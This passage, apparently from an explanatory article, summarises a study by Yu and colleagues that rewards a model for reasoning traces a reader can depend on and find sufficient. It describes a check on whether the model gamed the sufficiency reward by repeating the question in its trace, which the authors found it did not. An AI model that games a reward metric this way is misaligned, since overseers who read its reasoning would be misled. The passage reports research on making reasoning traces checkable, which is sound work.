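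Jia, Huang, Chen and their colleagues didn't run this test. Yu and colleagues came closer by adding a reward for either dependence or sufficiency. Rewarding one generally raised the other as well, which suggests that the model learned more than a trick for one score. To check whether the model was raising its sufficiency score by repeating the question in its trace, they removed any paraphrase of the question, and the gains remained. The traces became more useful to a reader, but accuracy on the puzzles stayed about the same as with a reward for the answer only.

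Accuracy did rise when Yu and colleagues gave the model examples of good reasoning before reinforcement learning. They chose eight kinds of puzzle on which the model's traces had been almost useless, and trained the model on traces written by OpenAI's o3-mini. With enough examples, dependence and sufficiency rose substantially, and final accuracy went from about 30% to between 50% and 63%.
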